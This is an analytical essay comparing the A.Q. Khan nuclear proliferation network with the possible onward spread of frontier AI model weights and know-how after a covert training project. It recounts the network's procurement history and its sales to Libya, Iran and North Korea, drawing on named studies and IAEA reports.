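# The A.Q. Khan network and the spread of frontier AI models: would one covert success lead to many?

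## What is secondary proliferation, and what would count as its AI counterpart?

Secondary proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability from a holder that itself acquired it recently or illicitly, rather than from one of the original powers. The main nuclear case is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer who led Pakistan's uranium-enrichment programme. He and associates in several countries sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya's order was the largest. It covered the technology for a plant of 10,000 centrifuges, some uranium to enrich, and a weapon design, according to *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute.

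The Khan case matters to anyone who has to police an agreement because one missed violation can lead to others. If inspectors miss a violation and the violator then sells or loses the capability to two others, there are three new holders instead of one, and the later two may be less cautious than the first. That added harm would justify spending more on detection and accepting more intrusive inspections. The same argument can be made for artificial intelligence (AI), where one secret project that trains a model past an agreed limit might lead to several more. Whether it would depends on what a holder can pass on, how willing the holder is to do so, and whether the recipient can use it.

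### The nuclear background

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms split when slow neutrons hit them and release more neutrons that can split other atoms. The two most important kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so states make it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and chemically separating the plutonium from the spent fuel. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves so similarly that separating the two is difficult and expensive. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a shortage of usable material is the main constraint on building a bomb. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) similarly describes getting enough highly enriched uranium as the hardest step for terrorists making an improvised device.

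Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent. Uranium at 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is usually 90 percent or more. Reaching reactor grade is slow, but going from there to 90 percent is relatively quick, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* explains, so a state that can make its own reactor fuel has already done the harder part. Such a state's breakout time is how long it would need to make enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon.

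Khan's network dealt mainly in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that hold uranium in gaseous form. According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the spin drives the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall, the gas near the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235, and the richer gas goes on to the next machine. Barzashka and Oelrich note in *Enrichment Cascades* that no existing centrifuge can bring natural uranium even to reactor level by itself, so a plant usually holds thousands, linked in groups called cascades. The centrifuge is also the most economical way to make reactor fuel, and it is particularly well suited to making a state's first weapon. Governments therefore can hardly abandon it and struggle to control it, which Physics Today's *The Gas Centrifuge and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* treats as a new kind of control problem.

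The main legal barrier is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT). The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. Article I forbids them to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or to help any other state acquire them. Article II commits all other members not to make nuclear weapons and not to seek or accept help in making them. Article III requires these members to accept safeguards, and forbids any member to supply them with nuclear material or enrichment equipment for peaceful use unless safeguards cover the material. Pakistan, whose nuclear programme supplied Khan's network, never joined the treaty, so it had none of these duties.

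Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not use nuclear material for weapons. The IAEA's Bulletin gives their objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces the phrase to INFCIRC/153, the document on what treaty members owe the inspectors. Timely detection, for uranium or for AI, means discovery early enough for others to act before the harm is done. A trade in machines makes timely detection harder because safeguards accounting tracks nuclear material, and a crate of centrifuge parts contains none. A customer can therefore collect most of a plant before there is any uranium to divert.

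### Second-tier supply and proliferation rings

*Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba 2004, *International Security*) distinguishes three problems that the Khan affair combined. In latent proliferation, a state complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or appears to, while building the ability to make weapons at short notice. In first-tier, or primary, proliferation, technology or material is sold by established suppliers or stolen from them. In second-tier proliferation, developing states bolster one another's weapons programmes through trade.

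Khan's career includes both kinds of supply. In 1975 he took design information and lists of component suppliers from an enrichment plant in the Netherlands to Pakistan, which makes the Netherlands a first-tier source. His laboratory then used the European designs to build two types of centrifuge, the P-1 and the P-2, which had about twice the P-1's output. (Inspectors' reports on Libya call them L-1 and L-2.) When the network sold those designs and machines abroad, the supply was second-tier.

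Braun and Chyba's larger worry was that second-tier suppliers would begin to supply each other, forming what they called a proliferation ring. Pakistan apparently bartered centrifuge technology for North Korean missiles, and North Korea reportedly shipped uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, to Libya, which would make North Korea both a buyer and a seller. In a fully developed ring, the members fill the gaps in one another's programmes and need nothing more from the established suppliers, so export controls on those suppliers no longer hold them back. Programmes become cheaper and shorter, and outsiders have less time to react. Braun and Chyba did not settle whether Khan's network was an early instance of this or a uniquely ambitious exception.

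They classed a supplier as first-tier if it belonged, or was a firm in a state that belonged, to either of two nuclear exporters' groups, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They classed all other suppliers as second-tier. Established suppliers of AI models have no comparable group, so the definition of secondary proliferation at the head of this section depends on how the holder acquired the capability. Both tests give the same result for Pakistan, but they would give different results for a long-established producer that had never joined either group.

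*Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery 2005) argues that the networks were shaped like wheels rather than rings, with a few hub states such as Pakistan at the centre and customers at the ends of the spokes. It also argues that the customers had not cut their development times by much because they lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and cannot get from drawings and documents. If this is right, a missed violation leads to more only when the violator becomes a hub, and outsiders can stop the spread by dealing with the hub. For both centrifuges and AI, the risk of further spread then depends heavily on whether a customer can go on to supply others.

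### The AI terms

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called weights. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through it, measures how far its output falls from the target, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power as the three technical inputs, which skilled people have to combine. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre.

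A trained model's abilities are stored in its weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Running the model, called inference, takes much less computing power than training it, and a developer can run many copies at once.

A capability can also spread without the weights. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that developers use to train better models, and they are found in code, documents and people's heads. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains another model to imitate its answers. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, counts distillation among the methods that could reduce the computing power or model size that advanced capabilities require. Weights, insights and outputs already move between organisations through publication, hiring, theft and open release.

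### Matching the parts

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare AI development with uranium enrichment. Miners dig uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and a plant enriches it to a low or high level. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, costly and potentially open to monitoring, and both products have safe and harmful uses. They acknowledge that the parallel is inexact, because uranium is the material being processed, whereas chips do the processing and data is their material. A chip therefore corresponds more closely to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

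*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) instead compares advanced chips to enriched uranium, a material for states to count and guard. Both comparisons lead to much the same policy, since both favour tracking chips, but they have different implications for onward spread. The uranium comparison implies that a state that guards its chips has guarded the critical item. If chips are like centrifuges, though, their product, the model weights, can leave the building while the chips stay where they are. The paper also calls for protecting the weights, but the uranium comparison makes that need easy to miss. The table treats chips as centrifuges.

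| Nuclear item | Nearest AI counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Design drawings | Algorithmic insights | Good. Both are easy to copy, and neither is enough without equipment and skill. |
| Centrifuge components | None close | A workshop can machine many centrifuge parts; very few firms can make advanced chips. |
| Whole centrifuges | Chips | Good. Both are physical, and a serious project needs thousands. |
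| Expert help | Staff who have trained frontier models | Good. Both bring tacit knowledge. |
| Weapon design | Software that turns a model into a deployed system | Poor. The design is useless without fissile material; a bare model is already useful. |
| None among the network's known sales | Weights | A finished product that its holder can copy at will. |

Even the good matches are inexact in places. Sastry and colleagues note that chips emit no radiation, which makes them harder than nuclear material to detect at a border. But chip smugglers have fewer suppliers to approach, because some steps in making chips depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group monitors has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

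Model weights are the serious problem for the comparison. Sastry and colleagues themselves find "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights". They note that information about weapon design has often not been enough to produce a weapon, because the recipient still has to do the hard industrial work. With published weights, a person with moderate expertise in machine learning can skip the computing that went into training them. Hendrycks and colleagues use uranium as an analogy elsewhere, but they compare published weights to a bioweapon "cookbook" that nobody can take back once it is out.

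The closest nuclear counterpart to handing over a model's weights would be a gift of finished bomb material. Braun and Chyba write that China supposedly gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons, though one US official called the transfer unconfirmed. Such a gift would have reduced China's own stock, whereas a supplier who copies a model's weights keeps the original, and the recipient can make further copies. Weights are unusable without chips to run them on, and they do not enable their holder to train the next model, just as a stock of bomb material does not enable its holder to enrich more. Khan's network sold the means of producing bomb material, and there is no sign that it ever sold weapons-grade material itself. An AI supplier could pass on weights, the means of training models, or both.

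### What counts as a covert AI success

A covert AI success is a secret project that trains a model beyond what an agreement allows, or beyond what others know to exist, without being found out in time. The second case covers a project that breaks no rule but leaves other governments wrong about where the frontier is. "In time" has the same sense as in "timely detection", so a project still counts as a success if inspectors uncover it only after its weights have reached a third party.

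The closest published idea is Kembery's "hidden models", which have dangerous capabilities and are unreported, unregistered or unlicensed where they are developed or used. That would include a modest but hazardous model from a small company that evades a national licensing rule. A covert AI success is narrower, because the model must exceed either the agreed limit or the known frontier.

By itself, such a project adds one holder. The AI counterpart of secondary proliferation begins with an onward transfer, meaning a single act by which a holder's capability reaches another party through sale, gift, theft or leak. An employee who sells the secret model's weights makes an onward transfer, and so does an intruder who copies them, even though the project's leaders never chose to share anything. A leading company that openly publishes the weights of its own model engages in primary proliferation,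 because it was an original developer. A rival that reaches the same capability through its own research has not received a transfer, even if its model appears a month after the covert one. This distinction affects any estimate of the harm from a missed violation, because inspectors who caught the secret project early could have prevented the sale and the theft, but the rival would still have developed the capability.

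## How did a programme built on stolen designs become a supplier to others?

Khan spent about ten years buying parts for Pakistan's own enrichment plant before he sold anything abroad. When he began to sell, he relied on many of the same people and routes.

### The designs from Almelo

In May 1972 Khan, a metallurgist who had just earned a doctorate in Belgium, took a job at FDO, a Dutch engineering laboratory. FDO was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, the consortium that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium for power stations. His thesis supervisor had recommended him, and *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for Norway's defence research establishment, found no evidence that Pakistan had planted him at FDO. Within a week he was visiting Urenco's plant at Almelo, which his limited security clearance did not cover. FDO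 had obtained the clearance partly on the ground that his wife was Dutch, but she was a Dutch-speaking South African with a British passport. Almelo's written security rules were strict, but its staff did not take them very seriously.

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. That September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. According to *Shopping for Bombs*, by the BBC correspondent Corera (2006), the government told him to go back and get what he could. Late in 1974 his employers asked him to translate documents on the newest German centrifuge designs, and he had 16 days with them unsupervised.

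Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO whom Khan had asked for pictures of centrifuges, says he warned his superiors in 1975. Dutch intelligence had begun watching Khan soon after he joined, but American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could learn more by watching him, though accounts differ on when. FDO moved him off enrichment work in October 1975. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers, according to Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*. A Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence in 1983, but he won an appeal two years later because he had never properly received the summons. Khan treated that as proof of innocence and maintained that he had taken only ordinary technical information that had been published long before.

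The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the blueprints. Pakistan's industry could not make most of the parts, so the blueprints were little help without the names of firms that could.

### Buying for Kahuta

Pakistan placed its first orders before Khan came home. In August 1975 S.A. Butt, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for equipment to control centrifuge motors. Khan joined the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission on his return, but fell out with it within months. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him a separate organisation, later renamed Khan Research Laboratories, with sole charge of enrichment. Its plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, first enriched uranium in April 1978, though Breivik and Toft date its full operation as late as 1984.

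According to Corera, Khan's buyers visited European businessmen at home, showed them drawings taken from Urenco and asked the price of a part. If the answer was $1,000, they offered $1,500. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) also reports premiums of up to 50 percent over the market price. Fitzpatrick edited a long study of the network, published in 2007 by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute.

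Much of this trade was legal, or close to it. The Dutch government asked two companies not to ship 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes to Pakistan, but no specific ban covered them, and the companies shipped them. Henk Slebos, a friend of Khan's from his student days in Delft, later claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European firms. Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, takes this figure from the Dutch researcher Frank Slijper. Mian also quotes the IISS study's judgement that the network benefited most from weak export controls and the fatalism of Western suppliers, many of whom reasoned that if they refused an order, someone else would take it.

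The programme depended on smuggling, and the Pakistani state supported it with money and exemptions. Khan could buy what he wanted at any price, and customs officers did not inspect the cargo planes he used, whether they were arriving or leaving.

### From importing to exporting

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering about twice as many components as Pakistan's programme needed. Western intelligence agencies were watching his purchases but believed he was working only for Pakistan and missed what the extra parts were for. His laboratory was also replacing its P-1 centrifuges with the faster P-2, which left it with surplus P-1 parts and machines.

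Khan therefore had surplus stock and foreign partners who had grown used to his orders. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005) gives two commercial reasons for the turn to exports: profit, and more business for those partners. The first major sale that Corera knows of fits this account. Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs at a meeting in a Dubai hotel in 1987. Khan did not attend, but some of his representatives did, along with several European businessmen. He received less than a quarter of the money. Corera concludes that the businessmen largely drove the deal, having realised from supplying Pakistan that other countries might pay too. Fitzpatrick likewise found that some intermediaries started deals on their own.

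From 1987 Khan and his colleagues also published technical papers on centrifuges that included details Western governments kept classified. The papers made it known that Pakistan had mastered the technology, and Albright and Hinderstein suggest that they may also have served as advertising. Khan's laboratory later promoted itself more openly, and one of its advertisements reportedly included a drawing of a mushroom cloud.

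The early goods were often poor. RUSI notes that much of the equipment was second-hand, apart from parts that a Malaysian factory made for Libya. Some of it was so bad that Khan had to send replacements. He could still charge a premium because governments buying in secret had few other sellers and nobody to complain to.

### Offers that came to nothing

The network offered its goods to more states than bought them. The best-documented refusal is Iraq's. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary claiming to represent Khan approached Iraqi intelligence. He offered a weapon design, help with enrichment and weapon manufacture, and materials from Western Europe through a company that Khan owned in Dubai. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, reconstruct the episode from papers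 that UN inspectors found in 1995 at the farm of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. Iraq's weapon scientists suspected a sting because Pakistan was an American ally, and they advised asking for a sample. Former leaders of the programme told inspectors that no sample arrived.

It is unclear whether this counts as a refusal. War began three months after the offer, and Albright and Hinderstein think the Iraqis may have lacked time rather than interest. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making any offer, and the IAEA had not resolved the matter when its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998.

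The evidence on Egypt and Syria is thinner. Albright and Hinderstein report, from an anonymous source, that Egypt is believed to have declined an offer. Khan may have met a senior Syrian official in Beirut in the mid-1990s to offer a centrifuge plant. Pakistani investigators reportedly concluded that his middlemen made Syria an offer but supplied nothing. However, Breivik and Toft record a claim at a 2006 US congressional hearing that the CIA had disclosed sales to Syria. Corera reports that towards the end of the network, intelligence agencies overheard Khan's associates talking about another customer, whom the agencies could not confidently identify.

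If the Iraqi papers are genuine, the buyer's distrust limited the spread in that case. A secret seller cannot easily prove that his offer is real, and in 1990 Iraq's scientists thought the offer of a bomb design from a Pakistani scientist was more likely to be an American trap. Khan's reputation may have reassured later customers.

### The network at full size

In the late 1990s, Libya ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, more than Pakistan's surplus could supply. Each P-2 has roughly 100 different components, so Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the order required about a million parts. The network decided to make the parts outside Pakistan, turning one laboratory's sideline into a manufacturing operation spread over several countries.

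Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman whom Khan is said to have treated like a son, organised much of it. He ran a computer company in Dubai as a front for shipments and payments. At least six workshops each made particular components. In December 2001 Tahir signed a $13 million contract with Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), in Malaysia, for 25,000 aluminium components. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies from parts imported from Europe and elsewhere. Tradefin, a South African engineering company, built the equipment for feeding uranium gas into the plant and drawing it off. It also tried and failed to make rotors, the tubes that spin inside the centrifuge, for the P-2.

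A workshop typically imported its materials, made its part and sent it to Dubai under a false end-user certificate, a document stating who would use the goods. Associates there repackaged the goods and sent them on to Libya. Dubai's free zone imposed few meaningful checks, and most of the items that inspectors later found in Libya had passed through it, some more than once.

Dividing the work this way kept most participants from knowing its purpose. SCOPE's representatives said they believed the parts were for Dubai's oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police accepted that the staff could not have known otherwise, although American officials reportedly doubted it. Tradefin's Johan Meyer, however, admitted to prosecutors that he knew his equipment was for an enrichment plant. Participants who did know also faced little legal risk. Fitzpatrick (2007) told the US Congress in *Nuclear Black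 Markets* that the network's activities broke no law in some of the countries involved.

Earlier proliferators had bought pieces from private middlemen and then had to fit them together, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*. By this stage Khan could offer what Albright and Hinderstein call "one-stop shopping": centrifuges, the tools to make more of them, a weapon design, and technical help when something went wrong. Fitzpatrick points out that the arrangement with Libya would have kept it dependent on Khan's advice for years, to his commercial benefit.

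Fitzpatrick counts at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen that dealt with Khan, and describes the network as a loose set of nodes, some of which acted as smaller hubs. This only partly fits Montgomery's description of the network as a wheel with a hub that outsiders can deal with. Khan was a hub, since he made the deals and supplied the designs, but several associates had their own customers and workshops. Fitzpatrick warns that removing the leading figures from such a network does not necessarily end the trade.

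### Money, prestige and resentment

Khan grew rich. His property included a hotel in Mali, a villa on the Caspian Sea and several luxury estates in Pakistan, and he reportedly took in more than $100 million from Libya alone. Iraqi intelligence officers thought in 1990 that he was after money. Corera doubts that greed explains Khan's actions, because he could have become rich on kickbacks from Pakistan's own programme without the risk of selling abroad. This is a reasonable argument about why he started, but it is less convincing for the Libyan contract, which was worth far more than the Iranian one and which Pakistan's own programme did not require.

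Corera puts more weight on resentment. Western governments tried to stop Pakistan's bomb in the late 1970s, and Khan came to hate a system in which a few states kept nuclear weapons and forbade them to others. He wrote in one of the technical papers that he wanted "to pierce the clouds of the so-called secrecy". Albright and Hinderstein add pan-Islamism, the belief in political unity among Muslims. This belief does not explain his choice of customers very well. North Korea is not a Muslim country, and Khan offered a bomb design to Iraq three years after the first sale to Iran, soon after the two countries had ended a long war.

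Prestige also mattered, especially in the dealings with North Korea. In the 1990s, Khan's laboratory and the Atomic Energy Commission were competing to build Pakistan's missiles, and the commission had Chinese help. Khan wanted his own missile for the funding and standing it would bring. North Korea had one it could trade.

Money was usually enough to motivate Khan's suppliers. Some firms and individuals in South Africa supplied both Pakistan and India, which were building weapons against each other. Perkovich (2006), in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*, calls greed the central motive but notes that these men also readily offered moral arguments. Peter Griffin, a British engineer who sold to Pakistan for decades and denies any part in the later exports, told customs investigators that the world would be safer if everyone had "a big stick". Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa who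 worked on the Libyan order, calculated that the plant's output would take about two hundred years to match Israel's arsenal. He also said he did not report the project because he was three years from retirement and would have lost his job and part of his pension.

### How much did the Pakistani state know?

On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, in English. He said he had started the transfers himself, called them an error of judgement and denied that the government had authorised them. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him within a day and confined him to his house. Pakistan let no outsider question him directly, so the IAEA had to submit written questions through the authorities. In 2008 Khan withdrew the confession in an interview with the Guardian, saying he had not made it of his own free will.

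The official account is that Khan acted for private gain and deceived his superiors. Musharraf argued that most of what Khan passed on was knowledge, which nobody could have detected leaving the country. Breivik and Toft answer that investigators found large quantities of hardware moving in and out of Pakistan over many years, and that the army guarded the programme closely. They also find it hard to believe that nobody asked how Khan, a state employee, had paid for his estates.

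The case against the official account is strongest for North Korea, because the Pakistani state itself wanted and received the missiles. Khan made at least 13 trips there and travelled with military personnel from his laboratory. He said that two army chiefs knew of the exchange. One of them, General Jehangir Karamat, denied it, and Musharraf insisted that Pakistan had paid for the missiles with money.

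Official involvement in the sales to Iran is harder to judge. According to two American officials, General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, told one of them that Pakistan might begin nuclear cooperation with Iran and the other that an understanding already existed. Beg calls the first account a lie. He later acknowledged that Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges, but said Khan had assured him that they were too old to be much help. The first Iranian deal came before Beg's appointment, so at most this evidence suggests that he tolerated or encouraged a trade already under way. Benazir Bhutto, prime minister for part of that period, said that she had forbidden nuclear exports and that the military must have known. Beg had refused her entry to Khan's laboratory. Khan's statements do not settle the matter, since he claimed at one time that people close to Bhutto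 had pressed him to sell to Iran and at another that army officers had approved.

The lone-actor account is most plausible for Libya. Fitzpatrick regards those sales as almost entirely private and beyond state control, and by then most of the manufacturing was done abroad. Some evidence counts against that account. In 1999 the government advertised procedures for exporting nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges, and at an arms fair in Karachi in 2000 staff from Khan's laboratory told a reporter that everything in their brochures had official approval for export. Pakistani intelligence said the brochures were not genuine.

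Corera thinks that Khan was, on the whole, a lone actor, but he also thinks that Pakistan's main intelligence service, the ISI, clearly knew what Khan was doing and had been writing reports on him since the late 1980s. Both can be true, because officials can know of a trade, benefit from part of it and not ask about the rest. Mian suggests that Pakistan's leaders may have preferred ignorance because it let them deny everything to Washington. The available evidence fits deliberate inattention better than either a state export policy or a deception that fooled everyone for some fifteen years.

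### What secrecy made possible

Khan needed the same privileges to sell nuclear technology that he had used to buy it for Pakistan. His laboratory at Kahuta imported illegally and could not submit ordinary invoices to auditors, so nobody outside it compared what he ordered with what it used. Customs officers who waved through smuggled parts coming in also waved through crates going out. Suppliers expected false paperwork and indirect routes, so they had little reason to question a new destination.

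Khan was also hard to discipline. He controlled the plant that made Pakistan's bomb material, and Albright and Hinderstein report that the government feared a crackdown on him would disrupt its weapons programme. By the 1990s he was a national hero, partly because he promoted himself. In 1998, scientists at his laboratory reportedly warned the authorities about suspicious activities, but he kept his post for almost three more years.

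A government can therefore intend to keep a secret capability to itself and still become the source of its spread. The risk depends on whether anyone with access can sell it, and a programme hidden from foreign inspectors may end up hidden from its own government too. Secrecy alone does not explain Khan's exports, since Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission also worked in secret and no comparable export business has come to light there. Khan also had full control of a complete technology, his own purchasing channels and a reason to use them.

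Musharraf removed Khan from the laboratory in March 2001 and later said that suspicions about proliferation had been a critical factor. By then the business could run without the laboratory, and Tahir signed the SCOPE contract nine months later.

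## What did Libya, Iran and North Korea receive, and what did they achieve with it?

Libya ordered far more from the network than Iran or North Korea did, but is the only one of the three that never enriched uranium. Iran received parts for about 500 centrifuges in the mid-1990s and had installed almost 3,000 by the end of 2007. North Korea probably received a couple of dozen centrifuges at most and now enriches uranium at two sites.

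The evidence is much better for Libya than for Iran or North Korea. After Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003, inspectors could go almost anywhere they asked. They had partial access in Iran, and they have never been inside a North Korean enrichment plant. Even in Libya, much of the history comes from what officials told them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which sums up the Libyan case, therefore uses two grades for a state's account. An account is "consistent" if it agrees with everything the inspectors know. It is "not inconsistent" if they have too little information to confirm it but no credible evidence against it, which is common when the events are decades old.

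### Libya

Libya was trying to build centrifuges before it had any known dealings with Khan. In the early 1980s a foreign expert began helping Libyan technicians develop one. According to Libya, he left in 1992 without producing a working machine. Libya did not lack uranium, since it had bought 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake from Niger between 1978 and 1981.

In January 1984 a senior Libyan official met Khan, who described what an enrichment programme would need and offered to sell the technology. The official concluded that Libya lacked the skilled people and industry for it, and Libya declined. If the date is right, Khan made this offer before he had surplus parts to sell, and three years before his European suppliers helped bring about the Iranian deal. Surplus stock and eager middlemen would then not explain the first offer, though they may explain why the business grew.

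Talks resumed in late 1989 and led to an agreement on L-1 technology. In January 1991 Libya received design documents and some components, but no complete machines. A Libyan scientific committee began to evaluate the drawings the next month. Libya told the IAEA that the deal then stalled because Libyan officials thought the information was worth less than they had paid, and because of the embargo the UN Security Council imposed in 1992. Much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

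Libya left all of this out of the chronology it gave inspectors in December 2003, which dated its dealings with the network from 1995. In 2007, members of the network told the IAEA about the earlier contacts, and Libya supplied the details only after that. According to Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, the omissions did not suggest that Libya was trying to keep a weapons capability. But they show that a government could give up its programme, open its sites and still leave out a decade of contacts, which inspectors might not have learned of without the suppliers' testimony.

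In 1995 Libya decided to revive its programme and went back to the network. Two years later it received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and components for 200 more. The components did not include rotors or magnets, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), so Libya could not have built working centrifuges from them without further deliveries.

Libya took between three and five years to get one ready-made L-1 to spin properly, depending on which test is counted. It told the IAEA that it had successfully tested a single L-1 by October 2000, but the 2004 report instead describes two successful high-speed tests between May and December 2002. The 2008 report does not explain the difference, and the dates may refer to different tests. By its own account, Libya never put uranium in any of the complete machines.

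From late 2000 Libyan technicians also worked on installing three small cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 centrifuges, but finished none of them. Together the cascades needed 92 centrifuges, more than four times the number that had arrived complete. In April 2002 Libya moved the equipment to another site for security reasons.

By then Libya had placed its much larger order for the more advanced L-2 centrifuge. It received two L-2 machines in September 2000, ordered 5,000 and then raised the order to 10,000. It also ordered the equipment to feed uranium gas into the plant and draw it off. Components began arriving in large quantities in December 2002 from suppliers in more than a dozen countries. The rotating parts, which the network's South African workshop had tried and failed to make, never arrived. In January 2004 the IAEA found the L-2 components still in unopened boxes.

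Libya had also bought a precision machine workshop through the network in 2001. Albright and Hinderstein think the workshop was originally meant to make spares and additional machines, but that Libya might have had to use it to make any component the network could not supply. Libya, the partner with the least experience, would then have had to do the hardest manufacturing job in the project.

Libya was also short of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. It had discussed buying 20 tonnes from the network and received about 2 tonnes, in 2000 and 2001. Two tonnes of the gas made from natural uranium contains less than 10 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms, in highly enriched form, as roughly the amount needed for a first weapon. Libya could not make the gas itself. In the 1980s it had ordered a modular conversion plant from a Japanese company, but the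 plant arrived without instructions for assembling or running it and without the equipment for the last step, which produces the hexafluoride. Libya assembled the plant in 1998, tested it without uranium and never operated it.

Braun and Chyba had cited reports that the 2 tonnes of gas came from North Korea, which would suggest that the network's customers had begun to supply one another. By 2008 the IAEA had established the cylinders' route, but it could not confirm the gas's origin because the impurities in it did not match those in historical samples. The best-known example of one Khan customer supplying another was therefore still unproved four years after the network's exposure.

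Besides selling to Libya, the network trained Libyan engineers. They attended courses in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East on supporting skills such as welding, power systems, quality control and computerised machining. But Libya told inspectors that nobody had given them practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge.

In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also gave Libya documents on how to design and manufacture a nuclear weapon. Libya said that it had done nothing with them and had not even checked whether they were credible. In 2004 the IAEA called this surprising, given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment. It also said it was practically impossible to prove or disprove Libya's claim that it had received no other weapon documents. Inspectors then visited military institutes, universities and missile workshops. By 2008 the agency had concluded that Libya's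 industry could not have designed or made weapon components, and had found no sign that anyone had tried. That conclusion is firmer than Libya's account of its intentions, because inspectors could examine the workshops themselves.

Libya is the clearest case of a customer that received a great deal but mastered very little of it. Its order for 10,000 centrifuges is weak evidence for this, because Libya gave up the programme while deliveries were still under way. The unopened boxes show that the project was interrupted, not necessarily that it failed. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that Libya could have assembled the plant in about four or five years if nobody had exposed the network, and that its intended output was enough highly enriched uranium for roughly ten weapons a year.

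The L-1 machines are a better test. Libya had 20 complete centrifuges for more than six years and could call on its suppliers, but it never got a cascade working. An estimate of four or five years for a plant of 10,000 more demanding machines depends on the network solving its rotor problem and its experts making up for what Libyan technicians did not know. Both were possible, but Libya's experience with the L-1 gives little reason to expect either.

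### Iran

Iran turned to the black market after failing to buy what it wanted openly. Its contracts with Western companies lapsed after the 1979 revolution, and in the 1980s it approached several other countries for reactors and fuel technology with little success. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization wrote to the prime minister on 28 February 1987 about acquiring centrifuge technology. The prime minister endorsed the plan on 5 March.

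Inspectors have seen only one document about what the network offered Iran in 1987, a handwritten page. The IAEA disclosed in 2005 that the offer included a disassembled sample centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 centrifuges. Iran says it received only drawings, specifications and some components of one or two disassembled centrifuges. After interviewing Iranian officials and members of the network, the agency judged Iran's account of the 1987 purchase "consistent", the stronger of its two grades. Iran also received a 15-page document on making uranium metal and casting it into shapes suited to a weapon, which it says it had not requested.

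Iran says it did little with the purchase for the next six years. By its account, three researchers studied how centrifuges behave, assembled them and worked towards making parts at home, and never asked the network for help. The IAEA found this account only "not inconsistent" with what it knew.

Iran then received a second, larger round of deliveries. It says the network approached an Iranian company in 1993 without being asked, but the IAEA could not confirm this. Two shipments, in March 1994 and July 1996, brought components for 500 P-1 centrifuges and a duplicate set of drawings, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). Libya had originally ordered most of these goods. When it decided not to proceed, the network sold what it had in Dubai to Iran instead, so Libya's decision did not reduce the spread.

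At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, the network gave Iran a full set of drawings for the P-2, a better centrifuge, to compensate for the quality of the P-1 components Iran had complained about. Members of the network confirmed this to the IAEA. In 1997 the network also replaced a batch of faulty parts.

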